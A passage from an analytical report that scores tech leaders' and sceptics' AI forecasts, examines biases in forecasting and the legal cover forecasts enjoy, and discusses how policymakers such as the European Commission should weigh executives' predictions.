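Zitron gave no date, so his forecast cannot be scored under the rules used for tech leaders. As Luu says, a defender could reply that Meta is dying but hasn't died yet. Still, all three companies grew faster in 2026 than in 2025, the reverse of what Zitron described. Zitron also said in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". This claim about the past was false, because the best models' time horizon on METR's tasks had grown about ninefold between 2024 and 2025.

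Zitron's revenue numbers were also unreliable. The journalist Timothy B. Lee checked a spreadsheet in which Zitron had estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion and suggested that the company's figures were inconsistent. Zitron had counted ten days in March twice, left out ten days in February and treated two months in the autumn as one. With those errors fixed, Anthropic's figures were consistent.

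Luu concludes that Zitron was wrong about almost everything, and compares him with Ray Kurzweil, who repeatedly forecast extremely fast progress that didn't happen. But Luu chose Zitron because many people cite him, and outspoken sceptics aren't typical of sceptics, just as Musk isn't typical of executives.

Marcus has a better record, particularly when he is betting against a specific forecast.

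| Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, as Musk forecast | End of 2025 | Came true |
| No system will solve more than four of ten set challenges | End of 2025 | Came true |
| Schmidt's forecast about AI mathematicians is "pure fantasy" | July 2026 | Missed, or right by two months on the strictest measure |
| Humanoid household robots will be "all demo and very little product" | End of 2026 | Still open |

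Marcus's ten challenges come from his bet at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Ordinary people can do some of them, but others, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, need exceptional talent. Marcus did well because he specified the tasks, how many AI would complete and by when. His one bad miss was on mathematics, which nearly everyone else also got wrong.

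Mathematicians could be too sceptical as well. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the Millennium problems. The claim cannot be scored because it set no deadline, but it looked wrong 15 months later. In the summer of 2026, weeks before the Navier–Stokes solution, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog argued that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians (Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*). Its main forecast, that mathematicians will keep their jobs in the short term, is still plausible.

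Some sceptics also change the test after AI passes it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have said it was time to panic if AI solved a Millennium problem. Now, he complains, people say that of course AI can do that and ask to be told when it does the next thing. Musk errs in the other direction, but he similarly replaces each missed date with a later one.

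On 31 August 2026 Musk forecast that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) says in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet, on this forecast and on the one from April 2024, and got no answer. The ten challenges also run until the end of 2027, so both men's forecasts can be checked then.

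## What biases run through the record?

Tech leaders' forecasts about cars and jobs have nearly always been too early. Their forecasts about the abilities of AI models and about China have been wrong in both directions. Commercial interest could explain many of the errors, but people with nothing to sell have made similar ones, and companies have sometimes underestimated their own products. The strongest evidence of bias comes from research on other forecasters, because nobody seems to have tested the heads of AI companies in the same way.

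### Dates that come too early

An unbiased forecaster misses early about as often as late. The table sorts some of the main errors by subject.

| Subject | Expected too much or too soon | Expected too little or too late | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities of AI models | Musk on AI smarter than anyone; Zuckerberg on AI engineers | Schmidt in 2017 on human-level AI; OpenAI in 2025 on scientific discoveries | Early, with clear exceptions |
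| Self-driving cars | Musk, Brin, Fields, Zimmer and Ammann | None | Strongly early |
| Jobs and the economy | Hinton on radiologists; Altman on disruption after GPT-4 | None | Early |
| China's position against the United States | Lee in 2018 on China taking the lead | Schmidt in May 2024 on how far behind China was | None |

The bias is clearest in forecasts about self-driving cars. Executives from five companies predicted when the cars would arrive, and all five dates were too early. If each forecast had been equally likely to be too early or too late, the chance of that would be 1 in 32. The evidence of bias is weaker than this figure suggests, because people remember these five forecasts partly for being wrong.

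The size of a forecast's error seems to depend on how much of the outcome the speaker controls. A company that trains a model also decides when to release it. A robotaxi has to cope with rare events on public roads, and AI changes a job only when managers, customers and insurers allow it. Each of these conditions can delay the predicted event but rarely speeds it up. Forecasts about China depend on what two rivals do, and either can act unexpectedly, which may be why the errors in those forecasts have no consistent direction.

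Many dates that were too early came from extending a trend. According to the Ninth Circuit, Tesla told California's vehicle regulator that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement" when he gave his dates. Kurzweil did the same with lifespans. Luu says Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. By 2016 he had moved the date from 2011 to 2029. He had also started from a gain of "almost a half a year every year", when the American figure was about 0.2 years.

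Extending a trend can be a reasonable method, and it beat most of the individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. It goes wrong when the forecaster rounds up the starting number, or when the trend measures something easier than the event being forecast. For example, miles between driver interventions measure how well a car drives with a human ready to take over, which is easier than driving without one.

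### Ranges that are too narrow

Optimism makes a forecast's best guess too favorable, while overconfidence makes the range around it too narrow. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey measured the two separately in *Managerial Miscalibration*. Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, they asked American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, to forecast the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. Each executive gave a best guess, a low figure that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The actual return should have landed between the low and high figures 80% of the time.

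In more than 13,300 forecasts, the actual return fell within the executive's range 36.3% of the time. Even in the calmest quarters, the share was only 59%. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, but it would have needed to be 42.2 points wide to hold 80% of the returns. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a wider range than that.

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) added later surveys. The share of returns inside the executives' ranges fell to 24.0% after 2011, bringing the overall share to 31.5%. The executives' average forecast matched the actual average return of 5.0%, so they weren't optimistic, but their ranges were too narrow. The ranges now averaged 14.3 points wide, while returns had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 17.1 points. If returns follow a bell curve with that spread, a perfectly centred range of 14.3 points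 will contain the outcome about 32% of the time, which is very close to the observed 31.5%.

The executives learned little from their mistakes. After a miss, they widened their next range by an average of 2.0 points. At that rate, they would have needed about 16 misses to reach a suitable width. They also widened their ranges less after each successive miss, and by the ninth they didn't widen them at all. The most overconfident quarter adjusted least.

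These results don't transfer perfectly to tech leaders, because a chief executive can influence a product launch but a finance chief can't influence the S&P 500. Only 5–8% of the executives answered each survey, so the respondents may not have been typical. But those who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ones for their own companies' projects, and a Japanese study found the same overconfidence in chief executives. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers take large risks and end up either at the top or out of a job. If so, successful founders may be even more overconfident than finance chiefs.

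Some of the public forecasts were narrow or highly confident. Amodei allowed only three months between the early and late ends of his forecast about code, and Musk claimed 99% confidence that unsupervised driving would work worldwide in 2027. Other forecasts allowed for more uncertainty. Amodei gave a range of one to five years for job losses, and Legg spread his probabilities for AGI over decades.

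### Do the errors help the speaker?

A speaker with a commercial bias should make errors that help the business and rarely ones that hurt it. The table includes both kinds of error.

| Statement | Effect on the speaker's business | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: self-driving in a year or two, many times | Helps | Too early |
| Zuckerberg: AI works as a mid-level engineer in 2025 | Helps | Missed |
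| Huang: smugglers aren't getting Nvidia's best chips into China | Helps | Wrong, as he later accepted |
| Huang: export controls will cost Nvidia the Chinese market | Helps, as an argument against the controls | Right direction so far |
| Altman: AI will find "novel insights" in 2026 | Helps | Came true |
| Schmidt in 2017: human-like AI is decades away | Undersells Alphabet's research | Probably too cautious |
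| OpenAI in 2025: "very small discoveries" in 2026 | Undersells its models | Far too cautious |

Three of the five statements that helped the speaker's business were wrong, all in the direction that helped it. But both statements that played down the speaker's technology proved too modest, so the speakers did not always exaggerate. Modest forecasts may also serve commercial interests by reassuring regulators, but an explanation that covers both boasting and modesty is very hard to refute.

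People without an AI company to promote have made the same kind of error. Of the futurists whose predictions Luu could score, Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. They had books and talks to sell, but their livelihoods didn't depend on one product. Microsoft's early leaders, including Bill Gates, had an enormous commercial interest in computing, yet Luu rated them much more highly than the futurists. He credits their deep knowledge of the field and the information they got inside the company. But their predictions were too vague about dates to score, and he chose the leaders from memory, so he may have remembered them because they were right.

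The best evidence for commercial bias is the change in Huang's tone about China in late 2025, when he went within a week from calling the United States "well ahead" to saying that China would win the AI race. His policy requests hardly changed. At the Washington conference where he sounded confident, he called for more energy production and for policies that would attract AI developers, with the goal of winning 80% of the global AI market, according to Axios. When he sounded alarmed, he complained about American regulation and Chinese energy subsidies. That suggests he chose his tone to suit the policies he wanted. But the remarks don't contradict each other, since he had said at the conference that America could still lose, and even on the day of his warning he put China slightly behind.

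### Warnings

Warnings about dangerous AI or lost jobs can frighten customers, make recruitment harder and lead to new laws, but they also advertise the product. Employers would pay a lot for an AI that could do half of all entry-level office jobs, and an AI dangerous enough to need a licence must be powerful.

Actions are a better guide than words to what leaders believe, because some actions have a downside for the speaker. Anthropic cautiously supported California's SB 1047, which would have applied to its own models, while OpenAI opposed the bill a year after Altman had asked for a licensing agency. Anthropic's position is therefore better evidence of real concern than Altman's request. It isn't conclusive, because a large company can more easily afford the paperwork a safety law requires than a small rival can.

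Many warnings are also attempts to change policy, which gives speakers a reason to describe the threat as nearer or larger than they believe it is. As a mild example, Schmidt overstated Beijing's target for 2025 in a 2017 speech calling for an American AI strategy. Huang's 2025 warning about China had a similar purpose, and he softened it within hours.

The speakers usually name the policy they want, so their desire to influence policy is easy to establish. But that desire is weak evidence of whether a warning is accurate. Schmidt was right that China would become a serious competitor, and a person who truly expects a disaster will also try to persuade governments to prevent it.

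### Claims that change after the date

Forecasters can protect their reputations by changing a claim to one that is easier to satisfy once its date has passed. Musk's claim changed from a million robotaxis to wider access to a test version of software that a driver had to supervise. Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of "the code", and later defended the forecast as true "at least at some places". OpenAI planned an "autonomous" research intern and then announced one that worked "under human direction".

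Changing a forecast is reasonable when the evidence changes, as long as the speaker admits that the old one was wrong. Altman has twice admitted this about his economic forecasts, and Hinton has partly admitted it about his forecast for radiologists. Luu found that poor predictors seldom examined their errors seriously. They often picked a few predictions that had come true, or sounded as if they had, and used them to promote new ones.

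Vanity can't be the only cause, because the finance chiefs also adjusted less with each miss, and they were answering a survey with no audience to impress. People who have held a belief for a long time may give new evidence less weight, so a leader who has predicted something every year for a decade may see another missed date as a small delay.

This is one of the better-supported biases because the changes in wording are well documented, although the examples come from only a few people. Critics of AI show the same bias when they make a test harder after a model passes it.

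### The press's preference for bold statements

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent about 20 years collecting predictions from experts on politics and economics. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock asked them to rate three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. The outcomes might be that a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election. He gathered about 82,000 predictions from 284 experts, and they were barely more accurate than random guessing, according to a newspaper column quoted by Marquette University Law School.

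Tetlock also found that the more famous experts made less accurate forecasts. In a passage of his 2005 book that Phipps (2010) quotes, he describes an "inverse relationship" between experts' judgment and their appeal to the media. Accuracy also varied with how experts thought. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, were less accurate on average than "foxes", who draw on many. Phipps's column therefore overstates the result by calling fame the only consistent predictor of accuracy.

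Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs nevertheless made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions. One spectacular success is therefore weak evidence that someone forecasts well. For example, Schmidt was nearly exact about AI mathematicians in 2025 and badly wrong about programmers the same year.

The link between fame and error may exist because journalists prefer confident people, or because attention makes people more confident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that experts who want media attention should be "strident", not "diffident", which would produce both effects. But the experts he studied were mostly commentators, and many of their predictions were outside their specialities. Journalists quote tech leaders because they run large companies, and the leaders mostly talk about their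 own industry. The result therefore probably applies more to which of their statements become famous than to which leaders do.

Selection by the press can create a bias even if no individual forecaster has one. Suppose an event will happen in ten years, and ten executives make unbiased estimates of the date with a standard deviation of three years. The earliest estimate will be about 5.4 years on average. If journalists report only that one, the public hears a forecast with a lateness ratio of almost 2, although the executives were right on average.

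News reports have also made individual statements bolder. They presented Schmidt's summary of a Chinese plan as his own forecast, and Suleyman's claim about tasks as one about the end of office work. They changed Amodei's "entry-level" jobs to all white-collar jobs and dropped the condition from Altman's threat to leave Europe. Most versions of Hinton's forecast left out "It might be 10 years." These are examples that checkers noticed, so they show that the distortion happens but not how often.

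### Why being wrong costs little

A "safe harbor" in federal securities law protects companies from investor lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they add meaningful warnings. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* describes how this applied to Musk's 2017 goal of making 5,000 cars a week, which factory staff had told him was unreasonable. In 2021 the appeals court ruled that the law could protect even a goal that relied on assumptions about present facts, and that disagreement inside the company didn't by itself prove an intent to deceive.

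Tesla's investors also failed in their suit over self-driving. In September 2024, a federal judge dismissed several of Musk's statements as puffery, or promotional talk, and let Tesla use the safe harbor despite its earlier settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that investors had failed to show that Musk's statements were false when he made them or that he intended to deceive anyone. The ruling didn't rely on the idea that his forecasts were puffery, though people often say the courts dismissed them as such. Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology might take longer than planned counted in its favour. The judges also held that Musk's financial motive wasn't enough, as he sold many shares only after the bad news was public and may have needed the money to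 buy Twitter. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. In January 2026 the same panel refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

In April 2026 Tesla asked a court to dismiss a second suit over its self-driving goals, brought by other investors, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, 2026, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*). GM won full dismissal of a suit over what it and Cruise had said about their robotaxis, according to its own lawyers (Paul, Weiss, 2026, *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action*).

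Customers have had slightly more success in court, but over claims about the product rather than forecasts. In August 2025 a judge let a group of Californian buyers sue Tesla jointly over its statement that the cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. The buyer who brought the case also relied on Musk's forecast of a self-driving trip across the country, but the judge wouldn't let the group sue over that (Tushnet 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*). Musk had made the forecast only four times, and one of the tweets drew about 300 responses, so most buyers had probably never seen it.

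On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit undid that partial success, ruling that buyers couldn't sue as a group over the hardware statement either, because they couldn't show that all of them had seen it. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the judges didn't decide whether Tesla had misled anyone. The case continues, but few buyers will pay a lawyer to recover $8,000 on their own.

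Companies face penalties for misdescribing products they already sell, or for the harm those products do. In December 2025 the California DMV decided that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). A judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, which Tesla avoided by dropping the Autopilot marketing (Electrek, 2026). In 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $200 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot (Techdirt, *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves*, 2025).

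The legal risk may be growing. Investors filed 7 AI-related securities suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first nine months of 2025, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Courts are applying the same rules on puffery and forward-looking statements to these cases, so a sincere but wrong forecast should still be protected. This protection gives leaders one less reason to be careful, though it doesn't make them optimistic.

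### What these statements can't establish about motive

A leader who says that a product will be ready next year may believe it, may be trying to raise the share price, or may be quoted only because the date was early enough to make the news. Readers can't tell which from the forecast alone. Financial interest can also be a result of optimism rather than its cause, because people who expect AI to arrive soon are more likely to start AI companies.

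There are also too few statements to establish a bias. Suppose that eight out of ten errors favour the speaker. If errors were equally likely to go either way, and the compiler noticed both kinds equally, eight or more would do so about 5% of the time, so the result would be reasonable evidence of bias. If the compiler noticed self-serving errors twice as readily as others, the chance would rise to about 30%, and the same result would be weak evidence. Musk's many statements about cars don't help, because they are evidence about only one person.

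Comparing what leaders say in public with what they say in private would be a better test. Tesla's letters to the California regulator in late 2020 and early 2021 allow a partial comparison. In January 2021 Musk said that the car would drive more reliably than a person that year. The Ninth Circuit described Tesla as "equivocal" with the regulator about reaching full autonomy by the end of the year. The public forecast was clearly bolder. But the letters concerned only a feature for driving on city streets, and they came from the company, not from Musk.

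## How much weight should policymakers give these forecasts?

Policymakers should take tech leaders' forecasts about the abilities of AI models seriously, but allow for those abilities arriving later than predicted. They should give much less weight to forecasts about jobs, China and regulation. Even a sincere forecast should usually change an official's view only slightly, unless the speaker names a measurable event or publishes data that others can check. The president of the European Commission cited chief executives' opinions as a reason for policy in 2025 and again in 2026.

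### The European Commission and "human reasoning"

The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time. In May 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that the next budget should be more flexible, because officials had committed 90% of the current one from the start (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). AI was one of her examples. She said that when the EU negotiated the current budget, "we" thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year."

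The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to find out where the forecast came from. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission eventually pointed to statements by Amodei, Huang and Altman. Von der Leyen's wording had also become bolder. That February, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she had said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." Three months later, she said "we" instead of "some".

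On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked the European Commission President to withdraw her claim about AI (MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025)). Their letter, which the blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reprints in part, called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. That reply is consistent with her word "approach", but the word also makes the forecast impossible to score.

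The executives' forecasts turned out to be more accurate than the old date. By December 2026, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. The scientists wanted the Commission to seek impartial evidence, but independent experts would not necessarily have been more accurate. Researchers surveyed in December 2024, for example, thought AI would need about three decades to solve a famous open problem in mathematics.

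The scientists had a stronger case about procedure. All three executives sell AI or the chips it runs on, and the Commission had to search for its sources after the speech. ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had used ChatGPT to generate a link in its reply to a document request, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The Commission said humans always oversee its use of AI.

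The forecast probably did little harm in von der Leyen's budget speech. Her case for flexibility didn't depend on it, because she also cited floods, storms and heatwaves, which nobody can predict seven years ahead. But *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), written by two of the letter's backers, argues that such speculation shapes larger decisions. It quotes a plan in which the Commission expects the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and notes that the EU wants to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

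Europe has other reasons to want data centres, including its dependence on American cloud companies, so the forecasts can't explain the whole plan. But a data centre and its grid connection are expensive and hard to repurpose. If demand for AI grows slowly, the EU will lose more on them than it would on a flexible budget.

### The call to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). On 12 September Amodei went further and urged competing companies to improve their models more slowly. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and an antitrust exemption to let the companies coordinate. Altman and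 Musk backed him the same day.

Four days later von der Leyen told the European Parliament that the chief executives had said "it is time to slow down with regard to self-recursive models", apparently meaning AI that helps to build its successors. She said that if the developers thought so, "we should" too (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*).

The executives did not all agree. Zuckerberg had argued the day before that competition already gave companies a reason to build safely. American officials and some executives also warned that slowing down could give China an advantage, as Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*.

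A call to slow down is more believable than a boast, because a slowdown could reduce the companies' sales. But a slowdown could also help the leading companies by making it harder for rivals to catch up, and an antitrust exemption would let competitors discuss their plans. The European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models since August 2026, so it no longer has to rely on what executives say about them.

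The measures von der Leyen announced were modest. The Commission would bring the main companies together to discuss pacing and would work with partners on evaluation, verification and early warning (European Commission, *State of the Union 2026*, 2026). The partners include Canada and the UK, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She gave no date for the meeting and did not name the companies.

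### From forecaster to adviser

Eric Schmidt had more direct influence. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advise it and the president, until the commission finished its work in 2021. In August 2020 he warned that, if the United States didn't act, people would ask in "10 or 20 years" how they could have missed the threat from China. Vanian (2020) noted in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China’s “high-tech authoritarianism”* that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups and held a huge stake in Alphabet. His warning is a conditional forecast, and nobody can score it before 2030.

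The commission published its final report in March 2021. About a week later, on a Hoover Institution podcast, Schmidt said that America was "not yet ready to win the upcoming AI competition" and that China was likely to dominate certain areas. He asked for:

- a technology council under the vice president
- $30–40 billion to help build advanced chip factories in the United States
- a federal university whose graduates would owe the government five years' work
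- a national network of computing power and data for AI researchers
- limits on China's access to key chip technology, to keep the United States two generations ahead

Congress adopted part of the commission's programme but didn't create the proposed council or university. In January 2021, before the final report, it passed a defence law that set up a national AI initiative and a task force to plan shared computing for researchers. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories, within the range Schmidt had named. A global chip shortage and lobbying by chipmakers also helped to win that money, so it's hard to say how much the commission achieved on its own.

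Some of Schmidt's evidence now looks weak. He called 5G, the latest mobile network technology, the "first red line" that showed America had fallen behind, because China had 720,000 base stations and America about 50,000. He feared that the most popular new applications would come from China as a result, but five years later the leading AI models were still American. He also warned about China's lead in quantum communications just after mentioning that he had spent that morning reviewing a quantum technology business he was associated with.

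The chip factories were a reasonable policy whether or not Schmidt was right about China overtaking the United States in AI, because they make the country less dependent on Taiwan.

### Should forecasts influence policy at all?

People who want governments to listen to tech leaders argue that insiders see models months before the public does. The record supports this argument for forecasts of what models can do, where Todd found the leaders closer than superforecasters or researchers. Hassabis's forecast about the Navier–Stokes problem was only slightly too early, and it drew on work at his own company. But insiders know much more about the next model than the one after it, and early access doesn't help them forecast what a hospital or an insurance company will do.

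In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A forecaster can get a probability from the record of similar events or from a well-tested theory. Neither exists for human extinction caused by AI, so they regard the estimates as personal judgements that look more precise than they are. They also argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

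The argument for giving AI forecasts little weight is strongest for events without precedent, such as the arrival of superintelligence. It's much weaker for next year's test scores, because forecasters have years of past scores and soon learn whether they were right. Forecasts about jobs fall in between, because economists can compare AI with electricity or computers but disagree about how good those comparisons are.

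A government that ignores forecasts also ends up making one itself. If it sets a seven-year budget with no money for surprises, it is assuming that little will change. The EU used to assume that AI would not approach human reasoning until 2050, which was a worse forecast than the executives'.

Policymakers can also choose policies that work reasonably well over a range of dates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that make society more resilient to shocks and argue that governments should try to reduce uncertainty about AI. The Commission defended its position in a similar way, telling RTÉ that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios".

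An official can test a policy by asking how it would perform if AI could do most office work by 2028, by 2035 or not before 2050. Hiring technical staff, testing models and requiring companies to report accidents would help in all three cases. Closing radiology training places would help only if AI software arrived early and hospitals then needed fewer radiologists, as Hinton expected.

This approach has limits, because measures that make sense for every forecast date tend to be mild. If a very dangerous model arrives in 2028, a system for reporting accidents won't be enough. Some decisions also have no middle option, since a government either lets Nvidia sell a particular chip to China or doesn't. In those cases, officials have to decide how likely the forecasts are to be right.

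### How far one statement should change an official's mind

A statement is evidence only if the speaker would have been less likely to make it if it were false.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will be able to do a certain job within two years, and a chief executive then predicts that it will. Suppose too that chief executives would make this prediction 90% of the time when it was true, but 60% of the time when it was false, because optimism attracts investors and customers.

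The event would happen in 20 of 100 such cases. Leaders would forecast it in 18 of those 20, and also in 48 of the 80 cases where it would not happen. Of these 66 forecasts, 18 would be right, so the official should raise the probability from 20% to only 27%.

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and tech leaders would make it 50% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. In 100 such cases, they would make the claim in 10 of the 20 where it was true and 8 of the 80 where it was false. Ten of those 18 forecasts would be right, so an executive's forecast raises the probability from 20% to 56%.

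| Leaders say it when true | Leaders say it when false | Official's estimate before | Official's estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 60% | 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 56% |

A leader who makes the same forecast every year, whatever happens, belongs in the top row. Musk's forecasts that self-driving cars are a year or two away come close to this, and they gave listeners almost no information about when the cars would arrive.

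Agreement between leaders adds less evidence than it seems to. If three chief executives each made the 90/60 forecast independently, the official's estimate would rise to 46%. But if they were all following the same trend and had the same reason to be optimistic, the estimate would stay close to 27%. The three executives the Commission relied on all profit when customers expect rapid progress, and Nvidia has invested in Anthropic and sells chips to OpenAI.

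A leader's reluctance to make a forecast can be more informative than an optimistic forecast. In the 90/60 example, leaders stay silent in 2 of the 20 cases where the event will happen and in 32 of the 80 where it won't. If a leader declines to give the forecast when a reporter asks directly, the estimated probability of the event should fall from 20% to about 6%. This is why Altman's admission that the economy was changing more slowly than he had expected deserved more attention than another optimistic date.

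### How to read a forecast, subject by subject

The adjustments in this table are rules of thumb based on a few dozen forecasts, many of which became famous because they were wrong.

| Subject | What to do with the date | When to ignore the forecast | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| What models can do on well-defined tasks | Treat it as the early end of a range; six months means six to 18 | No test or task named | The test, the score and the software around the model |
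| AI that works without supervision, including cars | Multiply by two to five | It promises "everywhere" or "any task" | Error rates, and how often people step in |
| Jobs and growth | Rely on employment and productivity data instead | The speaker has only shown what AI can do, not that employers will use it | The occupations, and the number of jobs |
| China's position | Use a recent measurement of the gap instead | "Winning" has no definition | The models compared, and tests that developers can't prepare for |
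| Effects of a law | Treat it as a bargaining position | The speaker doesn't say which clause does the damage | The product, office or investment at stake |
| AGI or superintelligence | Wait for a definition | The company decides for itself whether it has succeeded | A test that an outside group will run |

The range for unsupervised work comes from forecasts about self-driving cars. Those that came true took between 1.05 and about five times as long as the speakers had said, and many others have yet to come true. Software agents may do better, because mistakes in text and code are usually easier to correct.

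Stretching a forecast's timeline works best for short-term forecasts. Officials can still plan around a six-month forecast stretched to 18 months, but not around a ten-year forecast stretched to a range of ten to 30 years. They should also keep the original date in mind, because some forecasts about models' abilities, such as OpenAI's about scientific discoveries, have been too cautious.

Government officials who meet a chief executive can ask for a forecast of a measurable event, with a probability. They can also ask the executive to disclose any interests and share internal data.

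A forecast is more useful to policymakers if it names a measurable event. "AI will approach human reasoning next year" is too vague to check. A better version would be "A publicly available model will complete more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index by 31 December 2027."

Policymakers should ask for the dates by which the speaker sees a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of the event. Those dates show how uncertain the speaker is, and anyone can score them later. Policymakers should then widen the range, since the ranges American finance executives gave with 80% confidence contained the actual stock market return only about a third of the time.

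**A statement of interests** should cover the speaker's investments and the policies their company is asking for. Schmidt's case shows why both matter, since he had a stake in the industry that his commission wanted the government to fund. The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), which objects to the EU's envoy for industrial AI, quotes a rule that already requires the Commission to ensure its special advisers have no conflicts of interest. That rule covers advisers the Commission appoints, but not an executive whose public remarks end up in a speech.

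**Internal data.** Company records are the most valuable of the four because they let outsiders draw their own conclusions.

### What internal data can add

In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a model learns from large amounts of text by predicting what comes next, and the loss measures how poor its predictions are. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/4, its loss is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity is then 4, meaning its prediction is as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely options.

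OpenAI said that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The word "conceivably" makes this forecast impossible to score, but the data are useful without the forecast. Using those data, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown.

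An official can therefore accept that progress on this measure has sped up without trusting OpenAI's view of what will happen next. A company could claim that progress was accelerating even if it wasn't, but it would find it much harder to publish years of consistent figures showing a false acceleration.

The record still has weaknesses. OpenAI chose what to release, and it tested its models on predicting its own code. If AI wrote some of that code, it might be easier for newer models to predict, so a regulator should ask whether people or AI wrote it, and when. Nobody knows exactly how much more useful work a model can do after a given fall in loss. A regulator could ask for the same models' success rates on real tasks and the computing power used for each model.

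The White House could ask for such data in the AI risk report that its task force has commissioned from the president's council of advisers, which includes Huang and Zuckerberg. The task force could also require each forecast in the report to include an event, a date, a probability and the interests of the member who made it.

### Acting early or late

How much a forecast matters also depends on what a mistake would cost. A precaution that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $10 billion harm is worth taking if the chance of the harm is above 10%. An official who already puts the chance at 20% should take the precaution, and an executive's forecast that raises the estimate to 27% doesn't change that decision.

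If the harm would cost only $3 billion, its probability has to exceed 33% to justify acting, so the 56% estimate is high enough and the 27% estimate isn't. Officials should work out this threshold before they ask how good the forecast is, because often no plausible forecast would change the decision.

Waiting can be harmful because governments are slow to regulate. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and more than five years later the duties for high-risk systems still don't apply. AI can change a lot in much less time. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, rose from almost zero to more than 60% during 2026. A government that waits until everyone agrees a danger is near will probably pass its law too late.

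Acting early also has drawbacks. Lawmakers had to rewrite the draft AI Act because the Commission had proposed it before ChatGPT existed. Students who gave up radiology on Hinton's advice lost a well-paid career. Some early decisions are also hard to undo. For example, Nvidia's sales in China did not recover after Washington allowed a better chip.

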